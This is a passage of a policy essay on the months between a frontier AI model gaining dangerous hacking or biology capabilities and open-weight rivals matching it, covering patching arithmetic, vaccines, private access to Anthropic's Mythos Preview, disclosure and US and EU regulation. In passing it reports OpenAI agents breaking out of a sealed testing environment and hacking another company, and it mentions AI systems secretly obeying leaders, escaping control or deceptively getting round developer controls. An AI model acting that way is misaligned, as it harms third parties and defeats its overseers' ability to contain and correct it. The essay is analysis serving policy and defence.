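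The absence of a catastrophe so far supports Lambert, but a month or two is a short test. Criminals need time to adopt new tools, and victims often discover break-ins months later. His claim about April is weaker. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had spent more than four months using Mythos Preview and similar models to fix flaws. If the weights had come out in April, attackers would have had the same ability before any of that work. The lack of a catastrophe in September doesn't show that the window was unnecessary, because the window may have helped prevent one.

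The October flaws also do not show that open-weight models caused the trouble. Researchers and criminals can use closed models too, and the high number of disclosures that month partly reflects defenders finding flaws before criminals did.

### When a stronger model is enough

By the time attackers get a model with the dangerous capability, defenders usually have a better one. Whether this protects them depends on what each side can do with its model.

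*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) examines the related question of what happens when attackers and defenders both put more resources into a conflict. In their models of land invasions and cyberattacks, the extra resources help attackers at first and defenders later.

A simple calculation shows why this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers find a share a of them, and defenders find and fix a share d. If the two searches are independent, the number of flaws that attackers can use is:

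100 × a × (1 − d)

If a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find 10% of them, attackers will have about 9 that defenders haven't fixed. If each side finds 50%, attackers will have about 25. At 90%, the number falls back to about 9 because defenders have fixed most of the flaws. Giving everyone a better model can therefore make software less safe for a while and then safer.

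Now suppose that defenders have the stronger model and find 90 of 100 flaws, while attackers find only 50. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers are left with 5 usable flaws. But if defenders fix only 12% of what they find, the share of reported open-source flaws known to be patched in November, attackers have about 45. Using a model that found 99 flaws would reduce that number by less than one, while fixing half of the original 90 would reduce it to about 28.

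These figures assume that defenders choose at random which flaws to fix. Defenders would do better to start with the flaws that a weaker model could find, since attackers will soon have such a model. They could identify these flaws by running both the best open-weight models and the best closed models on their own code.

Even one remaining flaw may be enough for an attacker. But modern browsers and well-run networks have several layers of protection, so an attacker often has to combine several flaws, and fixing any one of them stops the attack. A stronger model is therefore most useful to defenders who control their own code, can update it quickly and have more than one layer of defence. A company like Google meets all three conditions, while a small clinic with old equipment may meet none.

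Defenders also need full use of their stronger model. Anthropic offers three levels of vetted access, the lowest of which is for purely defensive work. The Hacker News reports that safeguards at that level still blocked Claude Opus 5.5 on 46 of 50 hacking tasks, while those at the next level blocked none. A defender at the lowest level can analyse flaws but cannot attack its own systems as freely as a criminal could with an open-weight model.

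Programmers also introduce new flaws as they keep writing software, increasingly with AI, and AI-written patches can add more. The calculation leaves this out because it assumes that the program stays the same while both sides search it. If new flaws appear as fast as defenders remove old ones, defenders may never gain the advantage that Garfinkel and Dafoe expect.

### Biology takes longer

Knowing about a biological weakness does not let defenders fix it quickly. They can't patch the human body, and the closest equivalents take far longer than a software update.

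Vaccines are the best-known example. Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine received its first authorisation 326 days after scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020. The previous record for developing a vaccine, set with mumps in the 1960s, was about four years. By the end of 2021, only about half of the world's population had received a full course of any Covid vaccine.

CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time it takes to develop a vaccine to 100 days. That would fit within a four-month window, but the 100 days start only once scientists have identified the pathogen. Defenders who learn that a model can help people make dangerous viruses do not know which virus an attacker will choose.

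A stockpile can be used quickly, but building one can take years. The US government ordered a new smallpox vaccine for its emergency stockpile in late 2001, and regulators did not license it until 2007, even though smallpox was one of the best-understood diseases. Masks and other protective equipment are simpler to make and work against many pathogens, so a government could make more progress on stockpiling them in a few months.

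Another defence is for companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders and refuse those that match dangerous pathogens. Several large companies agreed on common checks in 2009, and the US government published guidance in 2010. Fifteen years later, US law still did not require every company to screen its orders. The checks take little time, but agreeing on them and covering every supplier has taken many years.

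A window of four to seven months is therefore long enough to expand existing defences against biological threats, but seldom long enough to create new ones. This is a strong reason to start preparing when a capability is forecast, as Toner proposed, instead of waiting until a model has it. If the forecast is wrong, less of the effort is wasted in biology, because vaccines, stockpiles and screening also protect against natural outbreaks or ordinary criminals.

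Attackers in biology are also slower, because someone with a helpful model still has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work. The harm could therefore come well after open-weight models gain the capability, which would give defenders extra time. But defenders can't count on a particular amount of time, because nobody knows how quickly a determined group would succeed.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

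Defenders who cannot finish their fixes in time have other ways to reduce the harm. Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues set out a framework for these in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They start from the observation that limits on who can use a capability become harder to maintain as it spreads, so society also has to reduce the damage that a widely available capability does. They divide such measures by the point at which each one interrupts the path to harm:

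| Measure | Aim | Example for hacking | Example for biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make harmful use less likely | Catching and prosecuting criminals | Screening DNA orders |
| Defend | Stop harmful use from causing the first harm | Patching software | Vaccinating people in advance |
| Remedy | Limit the damage after the first harm | Restoring systems from backups | Treating patients and tracing contacts |

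Glasswing belongs almost entirely in the second row of the table, where the work is slow because every flaw needs its own fix. Some other defences cover many flaws at once. Alongside its May results, Anthropic recommended safer default settings for networks, a second proof of identity at login, and thorough activity logs that help staff detect an attack. These measures improve security even if a patch arrives late.

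They also shorten the timetable, because a defender can skip getting access to a model and using it to find flaws. A hospital outside Glasswing could have started on 7 April by separating its medical devices from its office computers and testing whether it could restore its records from a backup. An organisation admitted to the programme in June could have done the same during its 56-day wait.

Remedies are especially valuable when nobody knows how long the window will last, because they work even against attacks that defenders did not foresee. But they cannot reverse every kind of harm. Good backups let a hospital restore files that criminals have locked, though the criminals will still have any patient records they copied.

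## What are the drawbacks of a long private period?

A private period has costs, and most of them grow the longer it lasts. Defenders need months to fix the flaws that a dangerous model can exploit, but each extra month may help them less than the last. Alex Stamos, the security expert who reviewed Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic, described two possibilities in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In the optimistic one, there is "a huge but finite pool of flaws", and each month of private searching leaves fewer for attackers. In the pessimistic one, every new model uncovers kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined, so extra time with the current model helps less and less.

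### Power that nobody else can check

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the journalist Kelsey Piper observed that a private company now had "incredibly powerful zero-day exploits" for almost every well-known software project, Platformer reports. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Anthropic was using these flaws to help defenders, but outsiders had to trust that it would keep doing so.

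In the extreme case, a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, a risk that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examined in *AI-Enabled Coups*. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could do much of their work, so a small group might manage without them. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems that openly obey particular leaders, AI systems that secretly do so, and exclusive access, where only a few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. A private period gives somebody exclusive access for as long as it lasts.

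During a long private period, a government may have access to a capability that others need for defence but cannot use. In early May the White House was blocking Anthropic's proposal to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations, while the NSA was already using it, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*. The administration worried about misuse and thought the secure facilities and monitoring needed for a larger group did not yet exist. Both concerns are reasonable, but the NSA, which spies on foreign networks, had a tool that most owners of those networks could not use to find their own weaknesses.

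A general release would be a poor solution, because it would give criminals the same power. Skill at hacking is also not enough to take over a country, and Anthropic's exclusive lead lasted only weeks. Davidson and colleagues themselves recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent parties, which a restricted programme can do. These replies are convincing for a few weeks' lead in hacking, but much weaker for a lead of a year or for a model that can do AI research, whose owner could use one advantage to build the next.

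### Use inside the company

A developer may use a model heavily while the public has no access to it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had in-house for about six months before releasing it. Companies have less reason to build strong safeguards for their own staff than for customers, and few outsiders can see how they use an internal model. If the model speeds up research, the company can build a better one sooner and use that internally too. The company's models could then become far more capable than the public or the government realises.

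Testing a model just before its release does not address this. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that such tests suit products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers, but an AI model can do harm while still in the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a sealed testing environment and hacked another company, as the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* recounts.

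Outsiders have difficulty establishing how much a private model speeds up research. The system card for Mythos Preview reported, based on a survey of employees, that the model made Anthropic's technical staff about four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered this very unlikely if it meant that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast. Its rough guess was 1.55 times.

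Both figures could be honest answers to different questions. An employee might need four times as long to do last week's work without AI, but some of that work may have been low-value tasks that nobody would have done without it. Anthropic published almost no details of the survey, so readers could not tell which question its staff had answered.

The difference matters because of what it implies for the speed of AI progress. Redwood Research assumes that about two-thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs. If AI makes staff work L times as fast and the number of chips stays the same, overall progress speeds up by a factor of roughly:

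⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

Progress is about 1.75 times as fast as it would be without AI help if L = 4, but only about 1.2 times as fast if L = 1.55. Over a six-month private period, the company would gain about four and a half extra months of progress in the first case and about one in the second. Its gain over rivals would be smaller, because they also use AI in their research.

Anthropic and Redwood Research also disagree about how large a productivity gain would be alarming. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times what it had observed. By the formula above, 5.3 times would be enough. However, Redwood Research is unsure of the formula's exponent and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.7, even a true fourfold gain would be enough to double the pace.

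The company could still use the model internally after releasing it, and the release would help rivals speed up their own research. Keeping the model private therefore makes the acceleration harder for others to measure or match, but doesn't cause it. A developer can take its own precautions, such as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, but no outsider could require that review or check how well Anthropic had done it.

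### Who gets protected first

The largest American banks gained access quickly. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, and within a week Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were also testing the model, with encouragement from US officials, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026).

European banks were not given access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reported that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said on 21 April that all relevant institutions should have access "to avoid competitive distortions". Michael Theurer, the bank's chief supervisor, wanted European governments to press Anthropic or Washington for access, according to it-daily's *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. Euro-area finance ministers discussed the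 problem on 4 May but did not reach an agreement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was the first EU body to be offered a place in Project Glasswing, about eight weeks after the project was announced.

Fortune (2026) reported that when the US order in June took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, many of Europe's largest companies lost a service over a dispute they had no part in. Within a week, more than 100 American and allied security experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

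Some defended the unequal treatment. Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, argued in CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* that Anthropic had made a rational choice, because the EU had no trusted body that could test such a model securely. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, warned that immediate, broad access would itself put Swiss banks at risk, because the model's findings could overwhelm security incident teams. Outsiders also benefit indirectly. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a bank in Frankfurt is safer too, although nobody in the programme is searching the bank's own payment software.

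Competition also shortened the time that organisations without access were at a disadvantage. By 11 May the European Commission was negotiating with OpenAI for access to a new model with similar skills, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reports that OpenAI also offered European banks GPT-5.5 to test their systems. But those left out can also turn to less careful suppliers. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the June restrictions encouraged AI development elsewhere, especially in Asia. A developer that excludes many customers for a long time may therefore help end its own lead.

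The lead developer of curl, an open-source project, was short of time as well as access. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that he signed a contract for access to Mythos Preview, then heard nothing for weeks. Eventually somebody with access scanned curl for him and sent a report. He did not much mind who ran the scan, because he had little time to experiment with the model. Security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, and his wife had begun to worry about his working hours. He asked companies that depend on curl for money so that the project could pay more developers.

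For a project like curl, a shortage of people is a greater disadvantage than late access to a model. When access came later, it added to the team's work. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about.

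### Claims that outsiders cannot test

A developer that withholds a model because it is too dangerous to release also prevents most people from checking that claim. After seeing the first scan of curl, Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that this left fewer easy bugs for Mythos Preview to find, and that the model might do better on other software. If the model had been public, thousands of programmers could have compared it with other AI tools on their own code.

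Withholding a model can also reduce a developer's legal duties. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, explained in The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* that Anthropic would have had binding obligations if it had put the model on the European market. These include risk assessment and adversarial testing. CEPA puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, EU guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as use that is essential to a service the company sells in the EU. There is no evidence that Anthropic withheld the model to avoid these duties, but another developer might.

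A few independent testers can make up for much of the scrutiny lost when a model is kept private. The UK's AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview six days after the announcement. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) notes that AISI found the model completed expert-level hacking tasks more than 70% of the time. This is better evidence of danger than one scan of an unusually well-checked program.

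But the developer usually decides who gets to test. Of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that the news outlet Politico contacted, only Germany's confirmed that it was discussing the model with Anthropic, and that agency had not been able to test it. The Decoder attributes Britain's better access to AISI's £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle such risks. Outside tests also can't settle every claim. Checking the fourfold productivity figure, for example, would require studying Anthropic's staff as well as its model.

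### Waiting while the danger seems contained

Defenders may put off expensive work if they believe the developer has the danger under control. Three days after the announcement, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*. The timetable also depended on rivals, but his statement made it sound as if it depended only on Anthropic and the government.

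A forecast can also reassure people too much. In a letter dated 3 June, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that Anthropic expected other organisations to have similar models within the next 18 months (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Eighteen months was the longest estimate in Anthropic's range, and GPT-5.5 was already public.

Warren complained in a letter that the Treasury had called bank executives to a meeting and asked for access to the model, but had continued to loosen bank supervision. Under a proposed rule, examiners could act on a weakness only if it was "likely" to cause a bank material financial harm. She argued that this would be hard to show for a flaw that nobody had yet exploited, which is the kind defenders need to fix during a private period. Her letter is weak evidence of false security, because she is a prominent opponent of the administration and because it began loosening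 supervision before Mythos Preview existed.

The immediate reaction was closer to alarm. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks that week, and the European Central Bank questioned lenders about their preparations. On the day of the announcement, Platformer quoted Stamos as saying defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs, and a deadline like that discourages delay.

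Even a well-prepared organisation can't wait long. On the earlier timetable, a launch partner with average patch times would have had to start patching within 47 days to finish before GLM-5.3 came out.

### What disclosure can fix

A developer can keep a model private without hiding its existence or its test results. Before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic briefed the US cybersecurity agency and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. It then published a long account of what the model could do. With their encryption findings, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government months before the public knew anything. These two kinds of disclosure help with different problems:

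| Drawback | Telling governments privately | Telling the public | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | Officials can check the company, but may gain power themselves | Courts, legislators and journalists can respond | The holder still has the capability |
| Internal use | Officials can ask for precautions | Researchers can challenge the company's estimates | The company's research still speeds up |
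| Unequal protection | Officials can warn essential services | Everyone can start on general defences | Outsiders can't search their own code with the model |
| Lost scrutiny | Agencies with enough expertise can test the model | Experts can examine the methods and results | Most experts can't repeat the tests |
| False security | Only those whom officials warn can prepare | Everyone learns that time is limited | Some will still wait |

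*AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes giving governments selected information about internal models. This reveals less to rivals than a public announcement, but it relies on the government to act in everyone's interest. The US government both used Mythos Preview and hindered wider access to it. Telling several governments would reduce the reliance on any one of them, but each additional government increases the risk of a leak.

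*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* divides useful information into four categories: what a model can do, how the company uses it, what safety measures apply, and who makes the decisions. A developer can report on all four without releasing weights or describing unpatched flaws. Anthropic disclosed a lot about what Mythos Preview could do, but much less about how the model affected the company's research. Publishing the survey questions, as Redwood Research asked, would have had little downside for the company.

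Disclosure is least helpful to people who need the model to protect their own software. They can still get some of the benefit if someone with access runs the model for them, as happened with curl. This gives them the findings without the capability, but it helps only if they have time to deal with the findings.

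## What should regulation do before and during the window?

Anthropic voluntarily disclosed most of what governments and the public know about Mythos Preview. A law can make such disclosure compulsory, require tests, restrict releases or fund defences. How well these measures work depends on what the law is trying to control.

Toner distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. The frontier is whatever the best models can currently do, and it stays expensive to reach because the leading developers keep spending more. A fixed capability is a specific ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, and it gets cheaper to reach every year. Regulators can follow the frontier by watching a few companies with enormous data centres, but they would have to watch more and more people to keep a fixed capability from criminals. Toner compares this to a world in which a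 nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until regulators have to scrutinise anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

The same policy can work for one goal and not for another. Toner considers export controls on chips useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many developers can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

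### Why a fixed computation threshold misses later models

California and New York both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts. But it covers only models trained with the most computation, and a dangerous capability is just as dangerous in a model trained with less.

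Suppose the first model with some dangerous hacking skill takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train, twice the legal threshold of 10^26. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, which is the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, another developer can match that model with less than 10^26 operations after 4.6 months. After a year, it needs about 3.3 × 10^25, a third of the threshold. The law would not count this second model as a frontier model, even though it is as dangerous as the first.

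Legislators could lower the threshold as training gets more efficient, but in this example they would have to divide it by six every year to keep pace. After three years it would be about 4.6 × 10^23 operations, close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and the law would cover many harmless models. New York's original bill also required that the computation cost more than $100 million. A threshold in dollars goes out of date even faster, because hardware gets cheaper too.

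The alternative is to test what a model can do. A capability test remains valid as training gets cheaper, but a developer may not know whether the rule applies until it has built the model, and a small developer may never run the test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests combining the two approaches. Officials would keep their detailed hacking tests classified. They would also publish a simpler screen based on computation or capability, and update it regularly, so that developers know when to expect a review.

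### Stopping the spread or preparing for it

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for permanently keeping catastrophic AI capabilities away from terrorists. Under their proposal, governments would track advanced chips, make companies protect model weights, and require safeguards against misuse. Toner objects that a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip within a couple of years, and that a system that tried to keep up would become steadily more invasive and less effective.

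A defender of nonproliferation can reply that even a temporary delay is valuable when the harm could be enormous and no good defence exists. Pilz and colleagues expect most capabilities to spread, but they think governments may have to restrict a capability that gives attackers a large advantage, for instance through a moratorium on particular lines of research.

Toner proposes accepting that a capability will eventually spread, delaying that spread a little, and using the time to prepare. She approves of keeping new models private for months before open equivalents appear. The weakness is that preparation may take longer than the delay, as it has for vaccines and much open-source software. She concedes that if several new threats arrived within a few years, "I don't particularly like our chances". But if controls on a given capability fail sooner or later, society needs the defences anyway,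 and starting late makes the problem worse. Her argument covers misuse by people, and she is less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on resilience and less on restriction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that limits on access are hard to enforce and concentrate AI in a few companies, which makes society more fragile. They prefer to put defences where attacks arrive. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can check the sender and the links.

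But resilience takes time to build, and restricting access is one way to get that time. Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters can answer that restriction also keeps the best tools from most defenders. This probably did little harm to curl's overworked maintainers, but it did more to a bank that had a large security team and no access.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the few developers at the frontier should have to assess risks before release, accept outside scrutiny, and register with and report to a regulator, with licences as one way to enforce these duties. Pilz and colleagues support similar duties because those developers are likely to encounter dangerous capabilities first. Critics worry that such rules would entrench the largest companies and give officials too much power over them. The rules would also do little about followers. Pilz and colleagues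 claim only that overseeing the biggest spenders addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". But at the start of the window, the first developer may be the only one that knows about the danger, so a duty to report it is useful even if the rules cannot stop the capability from spreading later.

These positions are closer than they sound. Toner finds that, when pressed, many people who call for nonproliferation want open releases delayed by a year or two and defenders given a head start. The main disagreement is over capabilities that nobody can prepare for in that time, probably including some in biology.

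### Before anyone outside has the model

Testing a model before staff use it widely can open the window earlier. This gives defenders more time before a follower arrives, though it does not delay the follower. Toner sees better forecasting of capabilities and delaying their spread as the two ways to enlarge the adaptation buffer. Tests need to be repeated because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model.

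Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, pointed out that the American and British testing institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track the models companies used internally. They suggested testing internal models continuously and interviewing or surveying technical staff. These checks matter most if the internal models are speeding up AI research.

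Their paper also recommends that developers quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research. A confidential report makes better use of the window only if the government can act on the report, and it does not lengthen the window. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would have to warn hospitals and utilities, has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

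Protecting the weights lengthens the window by making theft harder, though it doesn't slow rivals that build their own models. This protection has to begin long before the discovery. Clymer and colleagues expect that stopping the most capable attackers would take years of concerted effort, while open-weight models have recently caught up in hacking within four to seven months. If a legislature waited for a dangerous model before requiring better security, it would act much too late to protect that model.

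### While defenders are getting ready

Staged access, in which vetted defenders use a model before the public does, makes better use of the window. It lengthens the window only as much as withholding the model from everyone else slows copying. The organisations that joined Project Glasswing on 2 June started 56 days after the announcement. Regulation could shorten such delays by settling which defenders qualify before there is a model to share.

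The US government wants to help choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to dangerous models, but has published no criteria for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what each organisation does. A small water company could then find out whether it qualifies and fix any security problems before applying.

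Giving the government access first can also leave defenders less time to patch. In June 2026 the US government asked developers for access to models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center. On the earlier patching timetable, a launch partner with average patch times had 47 days to spare before GLM-5.3 came out, so it could have waited another 30 days but not another 90. The review doesn't delay defenders if it runs alongside the company's own tests, so a regulator should ask for access as soon as the model is ready for testing.

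The same order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for flaws, check the findings, and decide which patches come first. A clearinghouse could spare maintainers a flood of duplicate and mistaken reports, which has been one of the main obstacles to fixing open-source software. The order also told officials to look for grant money for new ways to detect flaws with AI. In 2026, however, flaws were being found much faster than they were fixed, so money for maintainers would probably have protected more software.

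### When the weights come out

Regulators can lengthen the window directly by setting conditions on open-weight release, the event that most clearly ends it. They could require a developer to test a model's hacking skill before publishing the weights, and to wait if the results pass a certain level. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and released its weights on 4 November. If a rule had required a 90-day wait after the unveiling, the weights would have come out on 21 January 2027, giving defenders another 78 days.

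Such a rule would also delay the benefits of open weights, and US courts might strike it down. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the constitutional right to free speech probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The paper nevertheless classifies limits on open release as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which US courts seldom allow.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the White House's framework for vetting advanced models would not apply to open models, according to three people familiar with it. At the time, in August, open models did not match the best American closed ones, but by December AISI had found one comparable to Claude Mythos 5. The case for an early look is stronger for open models than for closed ones because nobody can recall published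 weights.

Regulators can still limit some misuse of a model after its weights become public, because the strongest open models need data-centre hardware that many criminals would have to rent. Pilz and colleagues propose that large cloud companies verify their customers, monitor suspicious activity, and be able to shut down models that are causing harm. These checks could add months of delay for criminals who cannot get chips any other way. The delay would end once an equally capable model could run on a home computer, which Epoch AI estimates takes less than a year.

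Controls on physical inputs avoid this problem because they apply no matter who trained the model or how cheaply. If every supplier of synthetic DNA screened its orders, a terrorist with an unrestricted model would still struggle to obtain the material for a known pathogen. Screening makes the model's knowledge harder to use, though it doesn't slow the spread of that knowledge, and governments can start on it before any model is dangerous. Similar controls wouldn't work against hacking, which requires no comparable physical input.

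### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach of the laws now in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. In the earlier example of a capability that first takes 2 × 10^26 operations, a follower's model would stay above this threshold for about 20 months, but above California's for less than five. The European Commission can also designate smaller models that are just as capable. Providers must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed, sets detailed deadlines. These duties also cover open-weight models, but they apply only to models on the EU market.

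California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights and how they review risks before using a model extensively inside the company. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for either. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a young company could train a dangerous model before earning that much.

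New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, and the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). New York's deadlines for reporting incidents are shorter than California's. Most are 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred (Bloomberg Government, *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*). Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every three months (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

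The main reporting duties are below, with each deadline as a share of a four-month window:

| Law | What a developer must report | To whom | Deadline | Share of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations | European Commission | 2 weeks | 11% |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 2–12% |
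| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 12% |
| California SB 53 | Risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Normally every 3 months | 75% |
| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 2% |
| New York RAISE Act | Risks from internal use | Department of Financial Services | Every 3 months | 75% |

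Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### The discovery that nobody has to report

The deadlines for reporting incidents are short enough for a window of months, but discovering a dangerous capability, such as a model's ability to break into every major browser, does not count as an incident. Under New York's law, as Bloomberg Government summarises it, critical incidents include harmful unauthorised access to weights, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceptively gets around its developer's controls. California's definition is similar.

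If a foreign government stole a copy of the weights and kept it to itself, the two state laws might also require no incident report until somebody was hurt. The EU code is better here because it treats the theft itself as a serious incident and gives developers five days to report it.

The quarterly summaries of internal risk are the closest thing in American law to a report of a newly discovered capability. But a company that discovers a capability the day after filing a summary could wait three months to report it. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the public announcement, so a quarterly summary could easily have come after the announcement.

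New York's definition of catastrophic risk also has exceptions for information that is already publicly available in a similar form and for any "lawful activity of the federal government", according to the text published by the New York State Senate. A company would therefore not have to treat the NSA's lawful use of its model as a catastrophic risk, even if the NSA used it to break into foreign networks.

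A simple amendment would fix the largest gap by requiring developers to report confidentially, within 72 hours, that an internal model has passed a published level of hacking or biological skill. Reporting would take little extra work because the company has just run the tests, and 72 hours is about 2% of a four-month window. Setting the level would be harder, because officials would get too many reports if it were too low and would get them too late if it were too high.

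### Federal testing that is voluntary on paper

The United States has no general federal law on frontier models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a classified test of models' hacking skill and let the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then offer the government early access. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

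In practice the government has had more influence than the order's text suggests. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's export controls took Anthropic's newest models offline. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the programme is "voluntary" in name only, because companies have seen what can happen to one that displeases the government.

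The centre is a liberal think tank that often criticises the administration, but it accepts that a government may need to stop a dangerous model. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review. It warns that without such limits, a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a company's model to help its competitor.

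The framework's secrecy makes these concerns harder to dismiss. The White House completed it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who could see it. The Federation of American Scientists says that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes giving the assessments to government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. This would take extra time, but these centres already have secure facilities and technical staff.

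Congress is discussing several replacements. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws, which could end the reporting duties in California and New York. Officials could then learn less about internal models than they do now, unless the federal law had reporting rules at least as strong. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor as of 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

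### When the nearest follower is abroad

If Congress had banned American developers from publishing model weights, the ban would not have delayed the most important open-weight releases of 2026, which came from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. Criminals would have had Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro just as soon.

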